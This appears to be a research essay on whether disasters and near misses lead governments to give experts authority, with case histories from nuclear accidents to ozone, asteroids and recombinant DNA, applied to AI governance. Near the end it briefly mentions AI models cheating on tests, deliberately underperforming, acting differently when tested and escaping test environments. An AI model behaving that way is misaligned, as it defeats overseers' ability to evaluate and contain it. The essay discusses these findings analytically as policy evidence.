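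The difference from Chernobyl has several plausible explanations. The notification treaties already existed, so the most obvious gap was closed. Most of the fallout landed in the Pacific. The remaining negotiations concerned how countries should run their own reactors, which governments are much less willing to let others decide.

The Fukushima disaster gave experts more power within Japan than they gained from the treaties that followed Chernobyl. Japan's nuclear regulator had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and in 2012 the country replaced it with a more independent authority. Reactors cannot restart without that authority's approval, and in 2024 it refused a restart for the first time. Counting only treaties would wrongly suggest that experts failed to gain influence after Fukushima.

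### The Hart-Rudman commission and 11 September

The Hart-Rudman commission is the clearest case of experts proposing a new institution shortly before the disaster that led to its creation. The Defense Department chartered the commission, led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, in 1998 to review national security. In 1999 it warned that Americans would probably die in attacks on their own soil, possibly in large numbers. At the end of January 2001 it proposed a National Homeland Security Agency that would combine the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol.

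Officials heard the commission and did little. Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a bill in March to create the agency, but it did not advance. In May the White House announced its own review of preparedness under Vice President Cheney.

Even after the attacks of 11 September, the government did not immediately adopt the commission's proposal. Nine days later President Bush announced a White House office to coordinate homeland security, which was closer to the advice of a rival panel under James Gilmore, the governor of Virginia. Bush resisted a full department until June 2002, by which time members of Congress from both parties were pressing for one. He signed the law creating one in November 2002, fourteen months after the attacks. The department took in 22 agencies, far more than Hart and Rudman had suggested.

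The commission therefore reached the third level of influence, adoption. It had no say in how the department worked, since it had already disbanded and the department answered to a politician. It is also unclear how much credit the commission deserves, because a government that wanted to look decisive might have merged agencies anyway. Thornberry's bill at least shows that the idea was circulating before the attacks.

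A disaster can give some experts influence at the expense of others. Specialists in natural hazards lost influence after the September 11 attacks. They had spent years persuading FEMA to invest in reducing damage before floods and earthquakes, through measures such as better building codes and limits on building in floodplains. Birkland argued in *Lessons of Disaster* that many of their gains disappeared when FEMA became a small part of a department concerned mainly with terrorism. The decline had begun before the attacks, when the Bush administration ended the agency's main program for helping communities prepare. The reorganization made it worse, and when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, FEMA was less able to cope than it had been in the 1990s.

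### Brooksley Born and the derivatives market

Brooksley Born fared badly after a near miss in 1998, though she had given the warning. She headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a small American agency that regulated futures markets. She worried about over-the-counter derivatives, private contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a loan. Banks traded them in huge amounts outside any exchange, and regulators had little idea who owed what to whom. In May 1998 her agency published a paper asking whether this market needed more disclosure or other safeguards.

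The paper contained only questions, but Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission Chairman Arthur Levitt publicly objected to it the same day. They argued that even raising the issue could cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. All three were also experts, and they had far more standing than Born.

Four months later Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners, nearly collapsed. It had borrowed heavily and held derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden failure would spread to other firms and brought together 14 banks and securities houses, which put in about $3.6 billion to prevent it.

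This seemed to be the kind of event Born had worried about. Yet in October 1998, the month after the rescue, Congress barred her agency from regulating these derivatives until the following spring. Born left office in 1999. In December 2000 Congress passed a law that exempted most of the market from regulation.

After the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, Born got a hearing but no authority. Private firms had paid for the rescue, so the public lost nothing and defenders of the existing rules could present the rescue as a success. Greenspan told Congress that direct regulation would push hedge funds abroad. Born led an institution and had a fairly clear example, but she had no detailed proposal and few allies, and her opponents led more powerful institutions.

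In 2008 the government had to rescue the insurer AIG, which had sold protection on mortgage-linked securities through derivatives of the kind Born had asked about. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required many standardized derivatives to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect money from both in advance. It also gave Born's old agency power over most of the market. Gary Gensler, who by then headed the agency, had supported the 2000 exemption as a Treasury official but had since changed his mind. The agency thus reached the fourth level of influence twelve years after Born's paper, and only after a financial crisis in which millions of people lost their jobs and homes.

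The LTCM crisis deserves more attention from people who hope for a limited AI incident. It was serious and well publicized, and it ended quickly with little visible damage. The government responded by reducing the power of the one regulator who had raised the problem.

### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003 and killed nearly 800 people. Health authorities contained it within about four months. In 2005 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to a thorough revision of the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks. The revision required countries to report any event that might become an international emergency and gave the WHO's director-general the power to decide whether to declare one. That power is narrow, since the WHO cannot force a country to follow its advice. The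 WHO's members had asked for a revision in 1995, so in this case too the disaster sped up work that was already under way.

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which began in 2013 and killed more than 11,000 people, showed the limits of these rules. The WHO did not declare an emergency until August 2014, months after the outbreak became known. Review panels called for better preparation and coordination. The WHO reorganized its emergency work, but governments agreed to no new binding obligations. The panels' influence was mostly at the level of consultation.

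In September 2019, a monitoring board that the WHO and the World Bank had set up warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. COVID-19 appeared about three months later.

Governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted it in May 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 outbreak began. It covers preparedness and the sharing of vaccines and other medical supplies. Governments left the hardest part to a later annex, which is meant to settle how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them. The treaty gives the WHO no power to enforce it, and the United States did not join.

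Scientists cooperated much better than governments did during the pandemic. They shared genetic data in real time and developed vaccines faster than ever before, while rich countries bought most of the early doses and left the international distribution scheme short. Governments understood the problem, but their own voters wanted to be vaccinated first.

This sequence fits poorly with the idea that warnings accumulate until governments act. The largest disaster by far led to the slowest treaty, and SARS, the smallest of the three, led to a useful reform in two years.

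### What the successes had in common

In the cases where expert proposals were adopted quickly, people broadly agreed about the cause, an institution was ready to act, and somebody had already done much of the drafting. The 1962 drug law, the Chernobyl treaties, and the revision of the health regulations after SARS all met these conditions.

The Hart-Rudman proposal is a partial exception because the institution it needed did not exist. Creating a department took fourteen months even with the country united behind the government, though that is still fast for a change of that size. The Kemeny commission on Three Mile Island took about seven months, and it shows that experts can also write a good proposal after the event if a commission starts at once and a regulator already exists to carry it out.

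Born's case suggests a fourth requirement, that no one with the power to stop the proposal still wants to. The drug industry opposed Kefauver in 1962 but failed to stop him. The country's most respected economic officials blocked Born's proposal in 1998, but by 2010 the crisis had badly damaged the case for leaving derivatives alone.

Researchers on AI governance have studied several of these disasters to learn when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. They suggest five conditions: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political incentives favor cooperation, and a solution is available. The nuclear and health cases allow a rough test of these conditions.

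| Event | Conditions missing or doubtful | International result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island | Cross-border harm, political incentives | No treaty |
| Chernobyl | None | Two treaties in five months |
| Fukushima | Serious cross-border harm, political incentives | Non-binding plan |
| SARS | None | Revised binding rules in two years |
| Ebola, 2014 | Political incentives, a ready solution | No new binding rules |
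| COVID-19 | Agreed cause, political incentives | Limited treaty after five years |

The conditions fit these cases well in large part because the researchers drew them from most of the same cases, so the cases cannot also confirm them. The condition about political incentives is the biggest problem. It explains very little unless somebody measures the incentives beforehand, because it is easy to call them favorable when governments signed something and unfavorable when they did not.

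Of the other conditions, the presence of an institution cannot explain why the results differed, because there was one in all six cases. Still, the response to Chernobyl would surely have taken longer without the IAEA, since governments in the middle of the Cold War would first have had to agree on who should host the talks. Cross-border harm separates Chernobyl from Three Mile Island, but COVID-19 reached every country and still led to a weak and slow agreement. COVID-19 also lacked a fully clear cause. Scientists identified the virus within weeks, but governments quarreled over whether it had come from animals or a laboratory, which made cooperation between the United States and China harder. A ready draft is the most useful of the five conditions, because outsiders can check for it in advance.

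The conditions also concern treaties, which are a poor measure of expert authority. The 1986 conventions met all five but gave nobody the power to stop an unsafe reactor. National laws gave that kind of power to Kelsey's agency and Japan's new nuclear regulator.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these disasters largely because something changed afterward, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how often harm leads to influence. Even if experts gained new authority after only one disaster in twenty, they could have gained it after almost all of the most famous ones.

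Such a list leaves out cases in which experts got little of what they asked for, even though the cause was clear, an agency existed and the remedy was known. Natural disasters in the United States are an example. Floods, hurricanes and earthquakes are frequent, and specialists broadly agree that spending on preparation saves more money later. But politicians gain more from visibly helping victims than from preventing damage, and after most disasters Congress paid for relief and rebuilding. Birkland found that from 1988 to mid-1996, federal spending under the main program for reducing future damage was less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief. After the Mississippi basin flooded in 1993, Congress increased that program's funding, but communities could still get the money only after a disaster. Experts had lobbied for a program that would act before disasters, and they got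 a small one in 2000.

Hindsight also affects which experts we remember. Before 11 September several panels had offered different plans, and Hart and Rudman's looks prophetic partly because it resembles what Congress eventually did. Somebody will have predicted almost any large disaster, and many other people will have predicted disasters that never came. To measure how much a disaster helps experts, one would have to list the proposals made before it and then see which ones governments adopted.

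The conclusion also depends on the period studied. Someone who ended the derivatives case in 2000 would conclude that the experts had lost their influence because of a near miss, while someone who started it in 2008 would see a crisis followed by reform within two years.

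## Case histories of governments acting before the harm

There are at least two good examples of experts gaining authority before visible harm. American agencies banned most spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and biologists wrote the first safety rules for genetic engineering before it had made anybody ill. Asteroid defense is a more mixed case. In the 1940s, physicists also persuaded governments to act on a prediction, that an atomic bomb was possible, but the governments responded by building one.

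### DeLeo's theory of anticipatory policymaking

DeLeo's *Anticipatory Policymaking* defines "anticipatory problems" as those that people expect in the future and already worry about because the result could be catastrophic. Its American cases are nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming. Anticipatory problems usually lack the victims that ordinary problems have and the focusing events that some have, so indicators have to take their place. Somebody has to measure the hazard, find that it is getting worse, and convince legislators that the trend leads to disaster. American preparations for avian influenza roughly followed this pattern.

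Murphy's *Getting Ready for Disaster* quotes DeLeo's complaint that the public asks officials to ward off threats but legislators don't give them the funds to prepare. A post from UPEN, a British network of universities that work with policymakers, adds that the benefits of prevention are hard to measure while its political drawbacks are clear. If both are right, we would expect governments to act early mainly when the first step is cheap or somebody else pays for it. This fits the spray-can ban, the genetic engineering rules and the early asteroid searches, but not the bomb.

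### Ozone: from a hypothesis to a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, nontoxic gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability made the gases dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys ozone without being used up, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet measured any such ozone loss, but it would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

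Molina and Rowland called for a boycott of CFC sprays, and many people joined it. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosol sprays, said it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays. Federal agencies were slower. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission turned down an environmental group's request for action that July, saying there was too little evidence. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported Molina and Rowland's hypothesis but advised the government to delay regulation. A month later the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a phase-out anyway.

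The three agencies ordered the ban in March 1978. By then consumers had already cut fluorocarbon emissions from spray cans from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). The ban cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95 percent, a reduction that the Federal Register (1993) put at nearly half of all American CFC consumption.

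Congress had also changed the standard of proof. The Clean Air Act of 1977 let the head of the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health, without having to prove that it had done either. The act and the spray-can ban together refute the "never" claim, because in the first a legislature delegated power over a harm that nobody had observed, and in the second agencies adopted what scientists had proposed.

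They also show how hard it can be to say which experts won. The government followed Rowland, whom many colleagues considered an extremist, and moved faster than the country's most prestigious scientific body had advised. It could do so at little cost because roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and butane cans already existed.

Canada, Sweden, Norway and a few other countries restricted CFC sprays, but most did not, and producers found new customers in industries such as electronics. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, a treaty on research and monitoring that set no limits on CFCs. It did allow the UN Environment Programme to begin negotiating limits, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* explains.

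### Whether the ozone hole produced the Montreal Protocol

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Antarctic station was falling sharply every spring, to about 40 percent below its 1960s level. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, Shanklin had begun comparing the figures for an open day, expecting to show visitors that spray cans were harmless. Formal negotiations opened in December 1986, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to halve production of the main CFCs by 1998.

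In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that the treaty was "preventive action on a global scale", not a response to a harmful event. Many other accounts treat the Antarctic ozone hole as the cause of the treaty. Benedick said that most scientists at the time regarded the hole as an anomaly, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. He added that thirty years of measurements had found no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and that the available readings of ultraviolet light at ground level had fallen.

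Benedick shows that the negotiators had no proof, but the hole may still have influenced them, since people can be frightened by something that scientists cannot yet explain. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, argues that the discovery changed how people pictured the problem, from a fabric slowly wearing thin to a hole, which seemed much more urgent. Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* also accepts that scientists were still debating the cause in 1987, but calls the losses "a vivid backdrop to the negotiations". Shanklin thinks it helped to have a picture to show politicians.

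Estimates of how much difference the discovery made are weak. UKRI cites a 2015 analysis by the consulting firm Deloitte, which estimated that without the three scientists the treaty would have come five to ten years later. UKRI funds the British Antarctic Survey, so it has an interest in a high estimate. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, argues that American or Japanese researchers would soon have reported the hole, with much the same effect on the talks. Japanese scientists had described unusually low readings in 1984.

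The hole also cannot explain why the treaty was so strong. In February 1987, nearly two years after the discovery, the chairman of the talks thought the largest feasible cut was 10 to 20 percent over the next decade. That September, governments agreed on 50 percent. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, gives much of the credit to public pressure, which American campaigners and scientists such as Rowland built up. The campaigners were so effective in Britain that its government asked the US State Department to restrain them. In Washington, opponents of the treaty suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed helped bring the question to President Reagan, who decided in favor of strong controls.

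The ozone hole probably made the Montreal Protocol come sooner, but the Vienna Convention had already made the negotiation possible. By a strict definition of harm, the protocol is a doubtful counterexample, because the public knew about damage to the ozone layer before governments signed, even though nobody could identify a person it had hurt. The less famous 1978 ban is much better evidence of a government acting before harm.

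In March 1988, after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, an international panel reported that ozone had declined over North America, Europe and other populated regions. Benedick says the report established beyond dispute that CFCs were to blame, while Grundmann reads it as showing agreement on the losses but not on their cause. Governments then tightened the treaty quickly, and the list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90. They could do this because the protocol already provided for regular revision, with advice from expert panels that had no power to change the limits themselves.

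### Why the producers gave way

Five chemical companies in four countries made most of the world's CFCs, and at first they fought regulation together. But in September 1986, an American alliance of about 500 producers and users accepted international controls. DuPont, the largest producer, supported a cap the same year.

Besides the science, American producers had commercial reasons to support a treaty. After the spray-can ban, they complained that European rivals had an unfair advantage, and a treaty would bind everyone. DuPont also had a head start on substitutes, having spent about $70 million on research in the late 1970s. Falkner (2005) reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that many observers thought the company was betting its technology would win a new market created by regulation.

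The 1987 treaty was a gamble because the substitutes were not ready. In 1988, producers did not expect to make the leading substitute for use in refrigerators on a commercial scale until 1993, though DuPont then raced to bring the date forward. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, therefore overstates the case when it says that DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives. In 1987 companies had a plausible line of research, and the treaty gave them a reason to finish it.

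European producers resisted longer. Benedick recalls finding an official European Community negotiating instruction written on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. In 1985 the British government stopped funding the Antarctic research that had found the ozone hole. The American chemical industry's trade association paid for it instead, because its members wanted to know whether controls were coming, even though they did not want them.

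### Recombinant DNA: scientists regulate themselves

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and put people at risk of cancer, so Berg set the experiment aside.

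In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining the DNA of animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, to set up an advisory committee. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world kept to the pause, although no law required it.

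In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what should replace the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that nobody should yet attempt a few kinds of experiment, including cloning genes for powerful toxins.

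The NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976 and made some of them stricter. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding. The experts' proposal had become official policy within two years of their letter, before anything had gone wrong. A committee made up largely of scientists advised on which experiments were acceptable, though the director of the NIH had the final word. The experts' influence here amounts to at least adoption and comes close to the power to decide.

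The scientists gave up fairly little, losing some months on most of the affected experiments and longer on the riskiest ones. In exchange, they kept control of how the public and the government understood the question. The organizers of Asilomar limited the question to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The NIH was also a convenient regulator for them, since its main job was to support their research, and its rules did not bind private companies.

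Outsiders did try to take control of recombinant DNA research. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months, then had a panel of residents review it. The panel allowed the research to go ahead with a few extra precautions. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the field, but biologists lobbied against them and none passed. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978 as no evidence of danger appeared.

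This case also refutes the "never" claim, but experts should draw lessons from it cautiously. The government gave biologists authority mostly over other biologists, in a field where companies had little money at stake. No one can show that the pause prevented an accident. Most of the feared experiments turned out to be safe, so some biologists later thought they had frightened the public needlessly.

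### Asteroids: a comet hits another planet

A large asteroid could kill most people on Earth, but the last one of that size struck 66 million years ago. A smaller object flattened a huge area of Siberian forest in 1908 without prompting any government to search for others. In 1992 a NASA working group proposed a network of telescopes to find dangerous asteroids, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but Congress did not fund it.

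In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter over a week, leaving dark scars, some as wide as the Earth. Astronomers had predicted the collision more than a year ahead, so people were watching through telescopes all over the world. While the fragments were still landing, a House committee voted to have NASA plan a ten-year search for objects more than a kilometer across.

The comet's collision with Jupiter was a proxy event, meaning one that shows how a hazard works without doing the feared harm to the people who have to act on it. It differs from a near miss because the comet was never going to hit the Earth. The collision showed that such impacts still happen, despite the objection that they belonged to the distant past, and it gave the experts pictures of one.

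The collision of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 with Jupiter in 1994 helped astronomers win a mandate to search for dangerous asteroids, but funding was harder to get. In 1998 NASA formally committed to finding 90 percent of kilometer-sized near-Earth objects within ten years, and it reached that goal around 2011. Other events in the four years after the collision, including a false alarm about an asteroid in March 1998, may also have contributed to the commitment. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by the end of 2020. It provided too little money, and NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline.

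On 15 February 2013, a rock about 20 meters wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. No telescope had detected it beforehand. The shock wave injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Because of these injuries, what governments did afterward cannot count as action before harm, although the damage was tiny compared with what experts feared.

| Fiscal year | Approximate NASA spending on near-Earth objects | What had happened |
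| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | $4 million | The 2005 search mandate was in force |
| 2012 | $20 million | The White House had proposed sending astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40 million | Chelyabinsk, the year before |
| 2016 | $50 million | NASA opened a planetary defense office |
| 2019 | $150 million | Engineers were building a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid |

Spending had already grown fivefold before Chelyabinsk, and it doubled in the budget that followed. Agencies start work on their budgets long in advance, so some of that increase was probably already being prepared before the explosion. The largest rise came years later and paid mostly for DART, a spacecraft that struck a small asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit. UN experts had also been working on a warning network for more than a decade and were meeting in Vienna on the day of the explosion. The General Assembly welcomed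 their plan that December.

Asteroid experts gained a legal mandate before asteroids had caused any serious harm in modern times, and later received a modest budget. They met little resistance because no industry profits from asteroids, and searching for them with telescopes does not require anyone to change their behavior.

### The physicists' warning before 1945

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realized in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. After German chemists split uranium in late 1938, he asked other physicists to keep their results secret so that Nazi Germany could not use them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published in the spring of 1939. Szilard attempted something like Berg's pause, but he was asking competitors in several countries, on the eve of a war, to give up credit for a discovery.

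Szilard then turned to governments. He helped write a letter to President Roosevelt, signed by Albert Einstein in August 1939, warning that powerful new bombs were possible and that Germany might be working on them. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, which began with a budget of $6,000. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. They thought the best defense against a German bomb would be the threat to retaliate with another.

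The estimate in the Frisch–Peierls memorandum led to a British study that helped persuade Roosevelt to back a full effort to build an atomic bomb in late 1941. At the time, no atomic bomb had hurt anybody, and the evidence consisted of laboratory results and calculations. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and is far larger than any of the other cases of governments acting on experts' predictions.

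In building the bomb, the governments did what the physicists had asked. The physicists had warned that a rival might get the weapon first, and building it was the obvious response. When some of them later asked for restraint, they had almost no effect. In 1944, Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb to avoid an arms race. The two leaders refused and agreed to have Bohr watched. In the summer of 1945, a group of scientists in Chicago asked the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman, who probably never saw it.

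The physicists had influence only as long as their advice served the government's existing goal of winning the war. This fits the political view of expertise. It also means that persuading a government early does not guarantee safety.

### What took the place of harm, and whether AI has it

In the ozone case, a chemical theory was enough to bring about the first ban, and a measurement helped to bring about the treaty. AI researchers also have measurements, including tests in which models cheat or deliberately underperform. The Option Space notes that such findings had not led to international action. Ozone was easier to measure because measuring it does not change it, whereas a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Chemists could also explain how less ozone would lead to more skin cancer, but AI researchers have no agreed way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from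 a test result. Officials therefore cannot follow any of the many AI indicators as they followed ozone.

Possible proxy events for AI are common. The Hugging Face breach is one, although it did some damage and so is closer to the Chelyabinsk meteor than to the comet impact on Jupiter, which did none on Earth. But a proxy persuades only people who accept that it involves the same hazard. The Jupiter impact met that condition because nobody seriously doubted that the same laws of motion applied to the Earth. With AI, many people doubt that a model's escape from a test environment is much evidence of how a far more capable model would behave.

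Many companies and countries are competing to develop AI. If the development of nuclear weapons in the 1940s is a guide, such rivalry can get experts very large budgets on very little evidence, but the money is for building the technology faster. How closely AI resembles nuclear weapons is disputed, but if safety experts stress that a rival is ahead, governments are likely to take this as a reason to hurry.

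Of the four, experts' control of their own work is the most tempting for AI researchers to rely on, since a fairly small number of companies build frontier models and could in principle agree to hold some experiments back. Berg's colleagues had two advantages that these companies lack. They gave up little by pausing, and much of their funding came from an agency that could enforce the rules afterward. An AI company that stops alone may lose customers and investors to one that does not. This is closer to the problem Szilard had with the physicists in Paris. DuPont accepted limits once it expected to profit from selling something safer, but it is not yet clear what an AI company would sell instead.

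## Statistical studies of disasters and policy change

To estimate how often disasters change policy, researchers need a list of disasters compiled without regard to what governments did afterward, rather than a selection of famous cases.

Some databases list natural disasters regardless of how well known they are. The International Disaster Database, EM-DAT, includes an event if it killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Researchers can use these records to compare governments that had many disasters in a given period with governments that did not. Without that comparison, the effect of disasters is hard to judge. If 60 percent of governments improve their policies after a disaster, but 60 percent of the others improve theirs too, the figure is no evidence that disasters lead to better policy.

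### Disasters in 85 countries

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) used data from 85 countries to test what they call the "disaster-reform hypothesis", the idea that frequent or severe disasters lead governments to reduce future risks.

The researchers measured policy change using the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 plan for reducing disaster losses that a UN office coordinated. Countries rated their own progress on each of the plan's 22 activities, such as early warning and public education, from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). The researchers then subtracted each country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015.

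The disaster data covered 10,976 events from 1970 to 2011. Most served only to establish what was normal for each country, because a flood that is routine in one place may be a national shock in another. The researchers divided each country's average for 2007–2011 by its long-run average. If disasters killed 40 people a year in a country between 1980 and 2011, but 100 a year between 2007 and 2011, its score for deaths would be 100 divided by 40, or 2.5. A score above 1 means an unusually bad period. The researchers did the same for the number of events, the number of people affected and the economic losses.

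| Country | Measure | 2007–2011 relative to the country's 30-year average | Change in policy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Deaths | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Australia | Deaths | 2.94 | 0 |
| Bangladesh | Number of events | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Sri Lanka | Number of events | 1.40 | 0.22 |
| Japan | Economic losses | 3.40 | 0 |
| Chile | Economic losses | 5.47 | 0.85 |
| Swaziland | People affected | 0.60 | 1.55 |

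Chile fits the disaster-reform hypothesis well enough that a historian could write a persuasive account of it, but Japan also had enormous losses and reported no change. Swaziland reported the largest improvement of all after a period when disasters affected fewer people than usual.

Nohrstedt and colleagues found no general association between disasters and policy change across the whole sample. Of the 85 countries, 63 reported progress on reform, but countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters reported no more than others and, if anything, slightly less. The researchers estimated trends for several measures of disaster and four baselines. The average slope was −0.08, and only six slopes differed significantly from zero. Accounting for income, type of hazard and starting score made little difference. Larger economic losses were associated with somewhat more progress in strengthening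 preparedness, although this depended on the baseline, and with less progress in research and education.

The scores are a weak point because officials graded their own governments. The researchers checked the reports against published research for only two countries, Swaziland and Chile, which had reported the most change. That check might detect exaggeration, but it would miss major reforms that a government didn't report.

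A bigger problem is that the disasters and the starting score both date from 2007–2011. If a country had an earthquake in 2008 and passed a law in 2009, the law would raise its starting score and make its later improvement look smaller. Theories of agenda setting predict that governments will act soon after an event, so the study may have missed some of the fastest responses. It also missed any that came after 2015.

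The scores also cover only preparation for natural hazards. Japan scored zero after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, but Nohrstedt pointed out in Uppsala University's summary of the study, *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*, that the Fukushima accident did change the country's energy policy. A country can give experts a great deal of authority after a disaster, as Japan did with its new nuclear regulator, and still count as unchanged in these data. The study is decent evidence that worse disasters do not regularly lead to better general preparedness, but it provides little evidence on whether a particular agency gains power.

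### What 549 cities did

City governments might respond more to disasters than national governments because they are closer to the damage. In *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022) matched 3,604 adaptation measures that cities in 69 countries reported for 2018 and 2019 with 673 disasters that had struck the cities' regions in the preceding five years.

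Forty-seven percent of the measures dealt with a type of hazard that had recently struck the region. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because a city on a flood plain has reason to build flood defenses whether or not it flooded last year. Cities with more disasters took more measures of this kind, but the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for city size, political stability and a few other characteristics. Large cities in stable countries took more measures regardless of how many disasters they had suffered.

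The number of deaths generally made no difference, but in politically stable countries, and in those that scored high on meritocracy, cities took more measures against the same hazard after larger economic losses. The researchers found no such effect in less stable or less meritocratic countries. They suggest that costly disasters may mobilize powerful businesses, while victims' groups have less influence. Wealth could also explain the pattern, since 227 of the 229 cities in the most stable countries were in rich countries.

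One study found that cities that had more disasters took fewer measures against other kinds of disaster, which is discouraging for experts whose hazard has not struck yet. After 11 September, flood and earthquake specialists in the United States had a similar experience when the agency they had worked with made terrorism its priority.

These data are rough because a mapping exercise counts as much as a sea wall and the cities did not report when they first adopted each measure. Some measures may therefore be older than the disasters thought to have prompted them.

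### Why earthquake experts did better than hurricane experts

Thomas Birkland came closer to identifying who was ready to make use of a disaster, which international averages do not show. He coded congressional testimony on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Oil spills and nuclear accidents set industry against environmental groups, and each side had its own reasons to emphasize a particular accident or avoid discussing it. Natural disasters have no comparable camps, because nobody profits from an earthquake as an oil company profits from shipping oil.

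Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, calls natural disaster policy a "policy without publics". Few citizens organize to demand better protection, so it depends on technical experts to press for it. His coding of the testimony suggests how much these experts mattered:

| Hazard | Main subject when witnesses discussed a specific disaster | Main subject when they did not |
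| --- | --- | --- |
| Earthquakes | Disaster relief | The federal program to reduce earthquake hazards |
| Hurricanes | Disaster relief | Disaster relief |

Witnesses who discussed a specific earthquake talked mostly about relief, as witnesses on hurricanes did. Prevention dominated only when witnesses discussed earthquakes in general. The common summary that earthquakes lead to talk of prevention and hurricanes to talk of relief leaves out this distinction. The focus on prevention came from scientists and engineers who kept raising the subject between earthquakes, not from the earthquakes themselves. There were too few hurricane specialists to do the same.

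Seismologists took decades to gain influence over U.S. policy. They founded a professional society in 1906, the year an earthquake destroyed much of San Francisco, while local boosters were denying the danger. The danger was harder to deny after an earthquake struck Long Beach in 1933, and California passed a law requiring safer school buildings. The National Academy of Sciences produced a huge study of the 1964 Alaska earthquake. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, California passed laws on hospital safety and on building near faults. The scientists also had powerful allies, including Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. Congress created the national earthquake program in 1977 but didn't create a similar program for wind hazards until 2004.

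An organized profession can even use disasters in other countries. Birkland links two 1986 California laws to the 1985 Mexico City earthquake.

Earthquakes and hurricanes differ in several ways besides their scientific communities. Earthquakes come without warning, while hurricanes leave time to evacuate, so people dread earthquakes more and have a stronger reason to prepare buildings in advance. Large American earthquakes have been concentrated in California, so the same state government has had repeated chances to learn. Engineers can make buildings safer against earthquakes, while protection against hurricanes relies more on restricting where people build, which is generally unpopular. With only two hazards to compare, nobody can say how much of the result is due to the scientists.

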